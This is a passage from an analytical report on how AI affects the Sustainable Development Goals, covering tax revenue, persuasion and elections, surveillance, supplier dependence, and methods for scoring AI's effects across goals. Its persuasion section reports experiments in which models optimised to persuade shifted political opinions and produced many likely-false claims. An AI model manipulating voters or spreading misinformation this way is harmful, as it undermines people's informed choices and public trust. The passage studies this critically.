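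The researchers think the inspectors did better because they had knowledge that wasn't in the data. An inspector may know, for example, that a restaurant with low declared sales is full every night. The researchers calculated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Current AI might do better because it can read contracts and invoices that a simple risk score ignores, but it still can't use information that nobody recorded.

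### How AI could reduce tax revenue

AI could leave governments with less money even if it helps them catch tax evaders. Many countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so they would lose revenue if AI moved income from workers to owners. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) identifies this as a possible fiscal problem for countries that rely on taxing labour. Labour's share of income has fallen in the United States, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason.

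Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 in wages taxed at 30% and 40 in profits taxed at 15%. AI then moves 5 from wages to profits.

| Case | Wages | Profits taxed at home | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of recorded GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24.00 | 24.0% |
| Extra profit stays at home | 55 | 45 | 23.25 | 23.3% |
| Extra profit goes abroad | 55 | 40 | 22.50 | 23.7% |

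In the second row, the government loses 15% of the 5 that moved, which is the difference between the two tax rates. In the third row, it loses the full 30%. This can happen when a company replaces local staff with an AI service from a foreign supplier, or when a multinational company records its profits in a low-tax country.

Growth could make up for the loss if total income rose by 3.2% in the second case or 6.7% in the third. The IMF's high scenario, in which AI raises American output by 5.4% over ten years, would be enough in the second case but not the third.

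The official indicator for target 17.1, government revenue as a share of GDP, could understate much of the loss. Profits recorded abroad also drop out of the country's GDP, so in the third case the indicator falls by only 0.3 percentage points even though the government loses about 6% of its revenue. This loss equals 1.5% of the country's original income, more than many low-income governments spend on health.

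Low-income countries have fewer taxed wages to lose because so many of their people work informally. Profits leaving the country are a greater danger to them, especially if their companies buy most of their AI from abroad.

### Proposed tax remedies

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a more extreme future in which AI can do almost all valuable work. As labour's share of income approaches zero, so does the share of national output that a tax on wages can raise. They recommend moving first towards taxes on consumption, which owners of capital also pay when they spend their profits.

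In their model, a constant consumption tax of rate c has the same effect as a wage tax and a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at rate c/(1 + c). A 25% consumption tax thus equals a 20% tax on each (0.25/1.25). The table compares this option with others they discuss. Some of the objections are theirs, and the rest are practical problems governments would face.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main objection |
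|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | People pay when they spend, whatever the source of their income | Poor families spend most of what they earn, so they need money back, and informal sellers may evade the tax |
| Tax on AI services for consumers | The government taxes chatbot or robot services like other purchases | If businesses also pay it, they may avoid useful AI |
| Tax on robots or computing power | Owners pay for the equipment | It discourages investment, and companies can put data centres elsewhere |
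| Tax on exceptional profits | The government takes part of the return above what investors needed | It is hard to separate market power from a reward for taking risks |
| Public wealth fund | The government owns shares in AI companies | It must buy the shares first, and they may lose value |
| Windfall clause | Companies promise to share exceptionally high profits | The promise is voluntary and may not benefit other countries |

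A robot tax might also encourage companies to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood think this could be useful during the transition but would stop working once human labour had lost most of its value.

They also describe a later stage in which AI systems themselves use a growing share of the economy's resources, so taxes on human consumption no longer raise enough revenue. The government would then tax AI capital directly, weighing revenue now against leaving more capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%.

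For a low-income country today, a tax on imported digital services is more realistic than a wealth fund, because it needs no money in advance. Any of these changes could take years. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments made earlier tax reforms in response to major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.)

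### Persuasion in experiments

People are more likely to pay taxes or follow health advice if they trust the government, and elections let them replace a government that performs badly. AI can affect both trust and elections by changing what people believe.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary model moves people by 8 points, one that is 51% more persuasive moves them by about 12. About 40% of the effect remained a month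 later.

The UN panel reports that one model optimised for persuasion moved people who disagreed with it by up to 25 points on an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 20 to 45 is much less hostile to the idea but still leans against it, so a 25-point shift does not mean that a quarter of these people changed their votes.

Opinions about well-known politicians may be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

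According to the UN panel, evaluators rated 15% to 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion as likely misinformation, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

To change an election result, a chatbot must also reach enough voters and change their votes, and the changes must last until polling day. In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot has a serious conversation with 2% of voters, 5% of those voters change their vote, and 40% of these changes last, so only 0.04% of all voters switch sides. If half of all voters used an assistant with the same bias, and the other rates stayed the same, 1% would switch, which would change the gap between two candidates by 2 percentage points. Rival campaigns can also use chatbots, which may cancel out some of the effect, but a biased assistant that most people already use would be harder to counter.

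### Evidence from real elections

The UN panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of these countries held elections during that period or had them planned for 2024. In the United States, callers used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to discourage people from voting in a primary. These cases show that people are trying to influence elections with AI, but the number of deepfakes does not measure how many votes they changed.

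The clearest change in a political outcome was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after concerns about digital interference, the first such decision in European history. Test accounts on one platform had reportedly seen content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival, though the platform disputed this. The role of the platform's recommendation system remains contested, and no one has established how many votes it changed. The court acted on suspected interference, so the political effect did not depend on proof that AI had persuaded voters.

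The UN panel writes in one place that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but it is more cautious when it discusses the cases, and acknowledges that experts disagree. The evidence better supports this more cautious account.

Fakes can also weaken trust without persuading anyone of a particular claim. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. If people come to doubt genuine information, they may ignore a warning about contaminated water or refuse a vaccine, which would set back progress on Goals 3 and 6. Target 5.5 calls for women's participation in public life, but the panel warns that sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women, can discourage it.

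The indicators for target 16.10 would miss most of this. They track attacks on journalists and others who defend basic freedoms, and the number of countries with access-to-information laws, but do not measure whether people can recognise a genuine recording.

### Surveillance and unrest

AI can help a government stay in power without winning public support. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used records of police purchases and news data on protests to study facial recognition in China during the 2010s. Police bought more of the technology after local unrest. Because good weather makes protests more likely, the paper compared places with similar weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Good weather increased unrest less where police had already bought more facial recognition.

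The weather comparison makes it less likely that the result reflects differences between calm and troubled places. However, news reports miss some protests, and police who buy facial recognition may also tighten control in other ways. The researchers also found that companies with police contracts later produced more software, including for private customers, and became more likely to export.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. These imports tended to coincide with worsening institutions. They did not necessarily cause the decline, because a government that was already becoming more repressive might buy the technology for that reason.

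Newer AI could influence people through the information it gives them as well as through surveillance. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media, perhaps because the models were trained on material that those governments shaped.

If surveillance prevents protests, a country can look more peaceful while its people have less freedom. Other goals may also suffer, because officials have less reason to solve problems such as unpaid wages or a polluted river if people become too afraid to protest about them.

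### Dependence on a few suppliers

Governments depend on a small number of AI companies. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel. Many developing countries therefore rely on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt, as Dickinson reports.

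An AI supplier can raise its price, change its model or stop the service. Suppose a tax office replaces 200 clerks with a foreign AI service, and the supplier then doubles the price. The office may have to pay, because hiring and training new clerks would take months. It could reduce this risk by keeping some experienced staff and making sure it can move its data to another supplier.

Depending on a supplier that has little reason to support a country's languages can also lead to dangerous mistakes. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry without specialists to test the system might not discover such an error until it reaches patients.

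Governments can use their own computers to run open-weight models, which developers let others download. The supplier cannot then switch the models off, and sensitive data can stay in the country. But governments still need chips and trained staff, and developers can do little to stop criminals from removing the models' safeguards.

The panel finds that even most rich countries have too few technical staff in government to keep up with AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions about AI governance. Richer countries may therefore write rules that poorer ones have to follow, which would conflict with target 16.8, to give developing countries a larger role in global governance.

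### Why well-governed countries adopt AI sooner

Countries that use more AI may have better public services, but AI is not necessarily the cause, because a government with reliable records, trained staff and enough money can adopt AI more easily. "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in a United Nations (2026) press release.

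Suppose well-governed countries increase their tax revenue by 2% of GDP over a decade, with or without AI, while badly governed countries don't increase theirs at all. If only the well-governed countries adopt AI, then in a simple comparison of the two groups, AI would appear to have raised revenue by 2% of GDP, although it had no effect.

The error can also go the other way. Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, so someone who only compared places might conclude that the technology causes protests. The weather comparison indicated that it reduces them.

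Institutions also affect how much good AI does after a country adopts it. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This saved thousands from losing their sight because an existing care network could treat them. In a country without such a network, the same software might only detect the disease, without leading to treatment.

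The UN panel thinks AI may narrow differences in skill between people doing the same task but widen gaps between companies, regions and countries, and between workers and owners of capital. It cites the contrast between the American and Danish job studies as evidence that institutions matter, but this evidence is weak because the studies made different comparisons.

The panel acknowledges large gaps in the research. Most economic studies cover rich countries, large companies and formal jobs, but most of the world's workers are elsewhere. There are more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, standards and voluntary commitments, but few people have measured whether they work. Researchers also know little about how millions of conversations with AI together affect public trust or political participation. The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

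Governments could fill some of these gaps by introducing AI in randomly chosen districts first. Kenya could have tested its premium system in some of its 47 counties and compared how many people kept paying and received treatment there with the numbers in the rest. But it launched the system nationwide, which left no counties for comparison.

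## Scoring the targets and tracing links between goals

Researchers have run controlled comparisons on only a few of the ways AI affects the goals. To cover all 17 goals, they have mostly relied on experts who read the literature and score each goal or target. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), the best-known attempt, concluded that AI could help 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%).

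### How ten researchers scored 169 targets

The experts were the paper's ten authors. They worked in engineering, computer science, energy, ecology and related fields, and none listed an economics or development department as an affiliation. For each target, they looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder it. One or more of them searched the literature on a goal, then a colleague who had not taken part in the search challenged the result, and they discussed it until they agreed.

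In an earlier draft with the same title, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) list who did what. Ricardo Vinuesa, from a fluid mechanics centre at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, led the work on poverty, and Madeline Balaam, who works on interaction design, reviewed it.

Evidence for a score could come from studies of real-world use, laboratory results, reports from bodies such as the UN, or documented commercial products, but not from news reports or educated guesses. A single study was enough to score a target "yes", although most targets had several.

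A target can get a "yes" for both benefit and harm. For target 1.1, on extreme poverty, AI can help by finding poor areas in satellite images, but it may do harm by raising the qualifications people need for a job. The 134 targets with a benefit and the 59 with a harm add up to 193, so at least 24 of the 169 targets must be in both groups.

Vinuesa and colleagues also graded the evidence. A study got a weight of 1 if it had good data on the exact question and its results could apply elsewhere. A study with data but narrower application got 0.75, an anecdotal one 0.5, and a theoretical or speculative one 0.25. For each target, they counted only the strongest study showing a benefit and the strongest showing a harm. If those studies had weights of 0.75 and 1, the target added 0.75 to the total for benefits and 1 to the total for harms.

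| Goals | Targets | Helped | Helped, weighted | Hindered | Hindered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society (1–7, 11, 16) | 82 | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
| Economy (8–10, 12, 17) | 60 | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment (13–15) | 27 | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

The best evidence of benefit had an average weight of 0.90 and the best evidence of harm 0.66, so the weighting reduces the benefits by only a tenth and the harms by about a third. This doesn't mean the harms are less real. Showing that AI has changed a country's job market takes much longer than showing that software recognises oil spills, which a laboratory can do in a few months. Vinuesa and colleagues make a similar point, and add that people who work on AI have an interest in publishing good results. *Using the Sustainable Development Goals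 to understand and guide AI* states that published research is biased towards positive impacts and covers few parts of the world.

### Why a count gives neither size nor likelihood

A "yes" means somebody has published evidence of a possible effect. Each affected target counts as one regardless of the effect's size, so slightly better monitoring of oil spills adds as much to the count of helped targets as mass unemployment would add to the count of hindered ones. The weights don't solve this problem, because they reflect the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect or the probability that it will occur. A convincing laboratory result gets a high weight even if no government ever buys the system.

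The count also depends on how many studies exist. Suppose each study of a target has a 20% chance of reporting that AI helps. With three studies, there is a 49% chance that at least one does, and with ten the chance is 89%. Researchers have published far more about AI since 2020, so a new search under the same rule would probably find evidence of both help and harm for almost every target, even if AI's effects had not changed.

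The totals changed before publication. The 2019 draft had 128 targets helped and 58 hindered. It also listed as a finding that better information about ecosystems might lead people to over-exploit them. The published version calls this a conjecture that nobody has sufficiently documented. These small changes suggest that the team took care over its evidence, but they also show that the totals depend on what the team had read and how strictly it judged that evidence.

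Others have repeated the larger number without these qualifications. The United Nations says on a web page about AI that it could help accelerate "nearly 80%" of the goals. This figure probably comes from the 79%, but that was a share of the targets, and Vinuesa and colleagues found possible benefits and possible harms under all 17 goals. The page includes warnings about inequality and misinformation but no matching figure for harm, so a reader could easily conclude that AI is good for four goals out of five and neutral for the rest.

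### Sætra's critique and five groups

Sætra objected in 2021 that this was "more of a counting game" than an analysis of AI's overall impact. He complained, among other things, that evidence of a benefit is often also evidence of a possible harm. Software that recognises money laundering can help launderers work out what to avoid, and a system that tracks fish for conservation can lead illegal boats to them. Under the one-study rule, a published prototype is enough for the benefit to count, while the misuse is left out unless someone also writes about it.

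He also thinks the count treats the goals as if they were separate. His alternative sorts the goals by how strongly AI affects them, whether it does so directly or through another goal, and how far the effect spreads to other goals.

| Group | Goals | Sætra's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (work and growth), 9 (industry and innovation) | Large effects that spread widely |
| 2 | 3 (health), 4 (education), 11 (cities), 16 (institutions) | Direct effects that spread to other goals |
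| 3 | 5 (gender), 10 (inequality), 13 (climate) | Direct effects that spread less |
| 4 | 1 (poverty), 2 (hunger), 12 (consumption) | Large effects, mainly through other goals |
| 5 | 6 (water), 7 (energy), 14 (oceans), 15 (land), 17 (partnerships) | Small effects |

Sætra considers innovation AI's most important contribution. New knowledge helps with nearly every other goal, so he would credit the benefit once, under Goal 9, instead of counting it again under health, energy and water.

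Poverty is the clearest case of an indirect effect. Vinuesa and colleagues find a possible benefit for all seven targets under Goal 1, but Sætra attributes almost all of it to economic growth. AI rarely gives a poor family an income, but it makes firms and farms more productive, and poverty falls if poor people share in the gains. Exceptions such as Togo's use of phone data to target emergency cash are small compared with the effect growth could have, so Sætra's placing of Goal 1 seems right.

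The double counting affects the total. Vinuesa and colleagues count all 20 targets under Goals 1, 6 and 7 as helped by AI, while Sætra thinks those benefits come mainly through growth, innovation and infrastructure. Removing these targets would cut the number helped from 134 to 114, or 67% of all 169. That is still a majority, so double counting alone doesn't explain the optimistic result.

### Whether energy still belongs in the last group

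Before ChatGPT existed, Sætra put Goal 7, the energy goal, among those least affected by AI. He described AI's effects on energy as real but mostly indirect, and discussed the emissions from training models under climate instead. Data centres have since grown so much that his assessment is difficult to defend. Their electricity use is a direct effect, and the IEA's latest projection implies that it will reach about 3% of the world total in 2030.

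The case is weaker if Goal 7 is judged by its official targets. Access to electricity (target 7.1) still depends mostly on power lines and money. The share of renewable energy (7.2) could rise or fall depending on what companies build to supply data centres, and energy efficiency (7.3) might appear to improve. Worldwide, AI's effect on these three statistics is probably still modest.

On balance, Goal 7 belongs in Group 2. AI now affects it directly, and the effects spread to other goals because the price and reliability of power matter to factories, clinics and schools. Sætra himself noted that better access to energy would help Goals 8 and 9.

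The evidence-based method did not predict this well either. Vinuesa and colleagues cited estimates that information and communications technology could need up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. That figure looks far too high, although it isn't directly comparable with the IEA's 3% because it includes networks and devices as well as data centres.

### What theory adds and cannot verify

Sætra's approach can include harms that nobody has measured yet. Waiting for a study is a poor way to learn about a slow or irreversible effect, and he argues that it is impossible to find empirical evidence for every long-term indirect effect. Tracing how an effect passes from one goal to another also shows where it could stop, for example if the gains from growth never reach poor families.

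But Sætra gives no threshold for a "high" or "minor" effect, so his method provides no way to settle a disagreement about the groups. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) sorts the goals differently, grouping Goals 1, 2, 5 and 10 as indirect and describing Goals 13, 14 and 15 as strongly related to AI. Both schemes class poverty and hunger (Goals 1 and 2) as indirect. They differ on gender and inequality (Goals 5 and 10), which Sætra considers direct, and on oceans and land (Goals 14 and 15), where he expects little effect.

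The ratings for oceans and land differ because the 2026 scheme draws on the many existing uses of AI to monitor wildlife and model the climate, while Sætra doubts that better monitoring will save many fish or forests. A useful test would compare protected areas that adopted AI monitoring with similar ones that did not, and check whether illegal fishing or logging fell. Without such a test, both Sætra's low rating for oceans and the scheme's high rating are reasonable opinions.

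### Expert panels and newer scores

A Delphi study can reduce the influence of a single researcher. A panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *The Impact of AI in Sdg Implementation* (2024) describes a Delphi study with two rounds. The organisers invited 32 sustainability professionals, who needed only a basic knowledge of AI, and 12 completed both rounds. The panel rated AI's effect on a ten-point scale from highly negative to highly positive.

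The overall result was a positive score of 78.8%. This is an average rating, while the 79% that Vinuesa and colleagues found is a share of targets, so the similarity is a coincidence and doesn't confirm their finding.

The changes between rounds are more informative than the average. Goal 16, one of four goals rated "highly positive" in the first round, fell to neutral in the second, while Goals 6, 13 and 14 rose from neutral to highly positive. The study reports a strong consensus after both rounds. If the same 12 people can agree on nearly opposite rankings within a couple of months, their agreement is poor evidence about AI.

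Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, scored individual uses of AI instead of AI as a whole. They searched for studies of AI that people choose to use themselves, such as voice assistants and health apps, and selected 131 from more than 9,000 results. From these studies they listed 342 uses, linked each to one or more goals, and scored each link from −3 to +3.

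The average score was 1.02, which is slightly positive on the scale used. The highest average highlighted was 1.75, for Goal 2, but it came from only four scores. Goal 16 had a negative average (−0.21, from 14 scores), mainly because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots. Goals 1, 5, 6, 7 and 15 had no recorded uses. Sætra's argument about poverty would predict this, since apps don't usually end poverty.

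The evidence behind the average does not justify reporting it to two decimal places. For 221 of the 342 uses, nearly two-thirds, the studies contained no information about impact. For the other 121, the information came from earlier literature or, in four cases, from speculation, so none of the scores is based on new measurements. One researcher assigned the scores, and the team then discussed them.

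The scale is also lopsided. A "moderately positive" effect scores +2, but a "moderately negative" one scores −1, so one of each would average +0.5 instead of zero. This pushes the overall average upwards, though it's impossible to say how far without rescoring the studies.

### From targets to indicators

In *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability*, Gupta, Langhans and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the 2020 count, summarise an expert panel's discussion of measuring AI's relevance by indicator. Moving to indicators is attractive because they have units. A researcher can ask by how many percentage points AI changes the renewable share of energy, rather than whether AI could help with renewable energy.

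A hypothetical country generates 100 terawatt-hours of electricity, 40 from renewable sources and 60 from fossil fuels. New data centres use 10 more, of which 6 come from new wind farms and 4 from gas. The renewable share rises from 40% to 41.8% (46/110), so the indicator for target 7.2 improves. But fossil fuel generation also rises, from 60 to 64 terawatt-hours, which is worse for Goal 13.

Scoring indicators measures the size of AI's effects, but the results can mislead if each indicator is considered separately. The panel similarly concluded that researchers need to stop studying AI sector by sector and consider its social, environmental and economic effects together.

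### Scoring how one goal affects another

In 2016, Måns Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck proposed a seven-point scale for scoring the links between goals. They designed it for governments, whose energy and health ministries often plan separately, and it isn't specific to AI. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Ending discrimination against women and securing their full participation |
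| +2 | Reinforcing | Electricity powers pumps that irrigate fields |
| +1 | Enabling | Electric light lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | Education for all barely affects ocean conservation |
| −1 | Constraining | Climate policy narrows the options for supplying energy |
| −2 | Counteracting | Higher consumption works against cutting waste |
| −3 | Cancelling | Full protection of a nature reserve keeps visitors out |

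A link can be stronger in one direction than the other, as with electricity at home, which helps children study but does not depend on their studying. Nilsson and his co-authors also ask users to judge whether an effect is reversible and how certain it is, and they warn against copying scores between countries. Growing crops for fuel, for instance, can reduce the land available for food, but in the Nordic countries it has given farmers and forest owners a second market.

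Experts can score every pair of goals in a cross-impact matrix, a square table in which each cell holds the effect of one goal on another. The 17 goals have 272 directed pairs (17 × 16), which a committee can manage, but the 169 targets have 28,392. Weitz and colleagues chose two targets per goal for Sweden, which leaves 1,122 pairs. The Nordic Welfare Centre describes a project that uses a related method, SDG Synergies, to map how digital health care interacts with social and environmental goals.

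Researchers at KTH plan to use Google's Gemini language models to read thousands of documents and fill in the matrix for all 169 targets. This would save years of meetings. But if the models find only what researchers have published, the matrix will have the same gaps and bias towards good news as the 2020 count.

### Why correlations are a poor substitute

A correlation network uses statistics instead of expert judgment. Researchers take the official indicators for many countries and years, calculate how closely each pair moves together, and draw a link where the correlation is strong. After reversing indicators for which lower is better, they count a positive link as a synergy and a negative one as a trade-off. The method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it cannot show whether one goal affects another, or in which direction.

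Suppose that rising incomes lead families to buy internet access and also to feed their children better. Internet access and child health then rise together, even if neither affects the other. A government that mistook this correlation for cause and effect might pay for broadband in the hope of saving children's lives. Similarly, almost anything that grew steadily between 2015 and 2025, including the share of people with electricity, correlates with the spread of AI, whether or not AI contributed to the growth.

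Another difficulty is that the 231 indicators form 26,565 pairs, so a test that wrongly finds a link 5% of the time would produce about 1,300 false links even if no indicators were related. Comparing year-to-year changes instead of levels removes the steady trends, and holding income constant removes one common cause, but neither step proves that the remaining links are causal.

*Exploring the interplay between Planetary Boundaries and Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) used language models to analyse 40,037 climate articles for links between the goals and planetary boundaries, which are limits on how far people can safely disturb systems such as the climate and the land. An automated reasoner classed 28.3% of the interactions as true synergies, 21.1% as true trade-offs and 19.5% as neutral. In the remaining 31% or so, the goal and the boundary moved in the same direction because of a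 shared driver. If links between the goals are similar, a correlation network would misclassify many links with shared causes as synergies.

### An effect spreading through three goals

Researchers can also use a matrix to estimate how progress or setbacks on one goal affect the others. The example below uses invented numbers for growth (Goal 8), poverty reduction (Goal 1) and climate (Goal 13). A point stands for an agreed amount of progress on a goal, so a positive number is always good.

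Suppose AI directly adds 10 points to growth, adds nothing to poverty reduction, and takes 2 points off climate because of the electricity data centres use. These direct effects form a list, d. The matrix A gives the links between goals, with each column showing how one extra point on its goal changes the goals in the rows.

| Effect on | One point of growth | One point of poverty reduction | One point of climate progress |
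|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poverty reduction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Climate | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, 10 points of growth add 5 points to poverty reduction and take 4 from climate. The 2 points already lost on climate take 0.4 from poverty reduction and 0.2 from growth. These changes cause further changes, which get smaller each time. The total effect, x, is the sum of all the rounds:

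**x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …**

There is a shortcut. The total effect on each goal must equal its direct effect plus whatever it receives from the other goals, so x = d + Ax. Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Solving for x gives:

**x = (I − A)⁻¹d**

The table compares the direct effects with the totals, and then with what happens if a single link changes its sign.

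| Case | Growth | Poverty reduction | Climate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 10.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 8.0 |
| With the links above | 10.2 | 3.9 | −6.1 | 8.0 |
| Growth helps the climate (+0.4 instead of −0.4) | 11.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 20.4 |
| Growth worsens poverty (−0.5 instead of +0.5) | 8.4 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

In the second row, the links barely change the sum, but they move a lot of harm and benefit between goals. The loss on climate triples. Poverty falls even though AI has no direct effect on it in this example, which is what Sætra means by an indirect effect.

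Changing one sign then turns a sum of 8.0 into 20.4 or −2.2. Either change can be defensible, since growth can help the climate in a country that spends the extra money on replacing coal plants, and it can worsen poverty if a mine or plantation drives people off their land. An expert who is unsure about a single sign may therefore be unsure whether AI does more good than harm. Adding the scores also treats a point of climate progress as worth exactly as much as a point of poverty reduction, which is a political judgement.

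Applying the matrix to an estimate that already includes indirect effects counts those effects twice. Suppose a researcher reads that AI reduces poverty by 3.9 points, enters that figure as a direct effect, and then applies the matrix. The result for poverty reduction is 8.1 points, about twice the right answer, because the benefit from growth appears in both d and A.

Nilsson's scores can't be used directly in this formula. They rank links from weak to strong, but a +2 is not necessarily twice as large as a +1. If two goals reinforce each other with a score of +2, and AI adds one point to the first, each round of effects is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. The formula still gives −1/3 for the first goal and −2/3 for the second, which would mean that a benefit and two helpful links cause harm.

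Researchers can avoid this by shrinking the scores, for instance by dividing them all by ten, but the choice of divisor is arbitrary and affects the result. Halving every link in the three-goal example cuts the gain in poverty reduction from 3.9 points to 2.1. The formula also leaves out time, so a climate loss this year and a fall in poverty in 2040 appear in the results as if they happened together. Simulation models can include such delays.

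### Checking one AI application at a time

A hospital or city council that wants to buy an AI system needs to know about that system, and a score for AI in general is of little use to it. Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022), in *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, offer a method for this decision. (Virginia Dignum was also one of the ten experts behind the 2020 count.) Their framework, RAIN, turns broad values such as privacy into specific checks:

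1. Experts take a policy, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and split each value into parts. Privacy, for example, includes data protection and the right to privacy.
2. They list features an AI system might have, such as sending recordings to a distant server, and the people it might affect.
3. For each combination of a value, a feature and a group of people, they consider what could go wrong and write requirements to prevent it.
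4. A buyer ticks the features a particular system has, and only the relevant checks apply.
5. The result for each value is the worst score among its checks.

The paper's example is a voice-controlled home system that a public body is considering for elderly care. The system can operate the stove and has good safety measures for doing so. But it sends data away for processing so that the company can use it for marketing, which violates the users' privacy, so the public body rejects it. The developer could improve the privacy score by processing the recordings inside the home, which is an ordinary engineering task.

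Reporting the worst score prevents a company from hiding a serious fault behind many small successes. If a system passes nine privacy checks and commits the most serious violation (level 3) on the tenth, its average violation is only 0.3, but its RAIN score for privacy is 3. A tally of helped and hindered targets can hide serious harms, because readers can weigh the 134 helped targets against the 59 hindered ones and conclude that the harms don't matter much.

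The worst score works less well for deciding whether a system does more good than harm. A tool that saves many patients but handles their data badly would get the same privacy score as a useless tool with the same fault. RAIN suits cases where someone can fix the fault before the purchase, but it gives little information about harms that come with the benefit, such as the jobs a system replaces.

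RAIN also contains no links between goals. Brännström and colleagues expect that many small decisions like the one about the home system will together affect the goals, but they do not estimate this combined effect, and they had not yet field-tested tools based on the framework.

The *SDG Impact Assessment Tool* (2018) is closer to the goals and much simpler. Users assess their own project against each of the 17 goals, choosing between direct or indirect benefit, direct or indirect harm, no impact, and "more knowledge needed". They have an obvious reason to rate their projects generously, but the last option is an improvement on a yes-or-no answer. If Palliyil and colleagues had reported their results this way, "more knowledge needed" would have been the most common answer.

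## Statistical and simulation models of the whole

Expert scores can indicate whether AI might affect a target, but not by how much. Researchers can also study many goals at once with regressions or simulations. A regression uses past data to test whether places with more AI also made more progress. A simulation uses equations that describe an economy, a school system or the climate to calculate what would change if AI altered some of the numbers in those equations.

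### Regressions on the SDG Index

Most cross-country studies measure progress with the SDG Index, an unofficial score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* (2026) describes a backdated version, which applies the current 102 indicators and scoring rules to every year since 2000, so changes in method can't make a country's score jump. The index has complete scores on all 17 goals from 2000 to 2024 for 114 countries.

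Regressions on such scores give conflicting results even on whether AI helps. *From digital advancement to SDGs disruption* (Mai, Qing and colleagues, 2025) found that more AI went with a lower score in the G7 countries from 1995 to 2022. *Unlocking marginal SDG dynamics* (Ahmed, Pinzon and Rasheed, 2025) found a positive effect on average in the ten largest economies from 2000 to 2022. These two studies got opposite signs from mostly the same countries and years, since the ten largest economies include all of the G7. *AI and Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) covers 73 countries from 1993 to 2019 and reports gains on most goals but harm to jobs, gender equality and income equality, particularly in developing countries.

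Mai and colleagues' result also changes sign within their paper, where one alternative method suggests a positive effect. Under every method, higher unemployment went with a higher SDG score, even though the SDG Index counts unemployment against a country. They attribute this to workers moving into greener industries. It seems more likely that the unemployment estimate reflects something else that changed at the same time, and the AI estimate could have the same problem.

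Ahmed and colleagues found that AI appeared to hold back progress at the "25th quantile", which they suggest represents countries with lower scores and less mature AI. But their method estimates a separate effect for each country and year, and a quantile of those effects normally sorts them only by size. A negative value there means that at least a quarter of the estimates were negative, but doesn't show which countries they came from.

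### A worked example from China

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on the achievement of sustainable development goals*, give enough detail to follow a regression from start to finish. They compared 30 Chinese provinces from 2010 to 2023, which makes 420 observations, and scored each province on 121 indicators. Their main equation is:

**Score(i,t) = α₀ + α₁ ln AI(i,t) + γ Controls(i,t) + μ(i) + η(t) + ε(i,t)**

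Here i is the province and t the year. The term μ(i) removes permanent differences between provinces, such as a coastline, and η(t) removes anything that affected all provinces in the same year. The controls include economic development, trade and population density, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest, α₁, measures how the score changes with the logarithm of AI.

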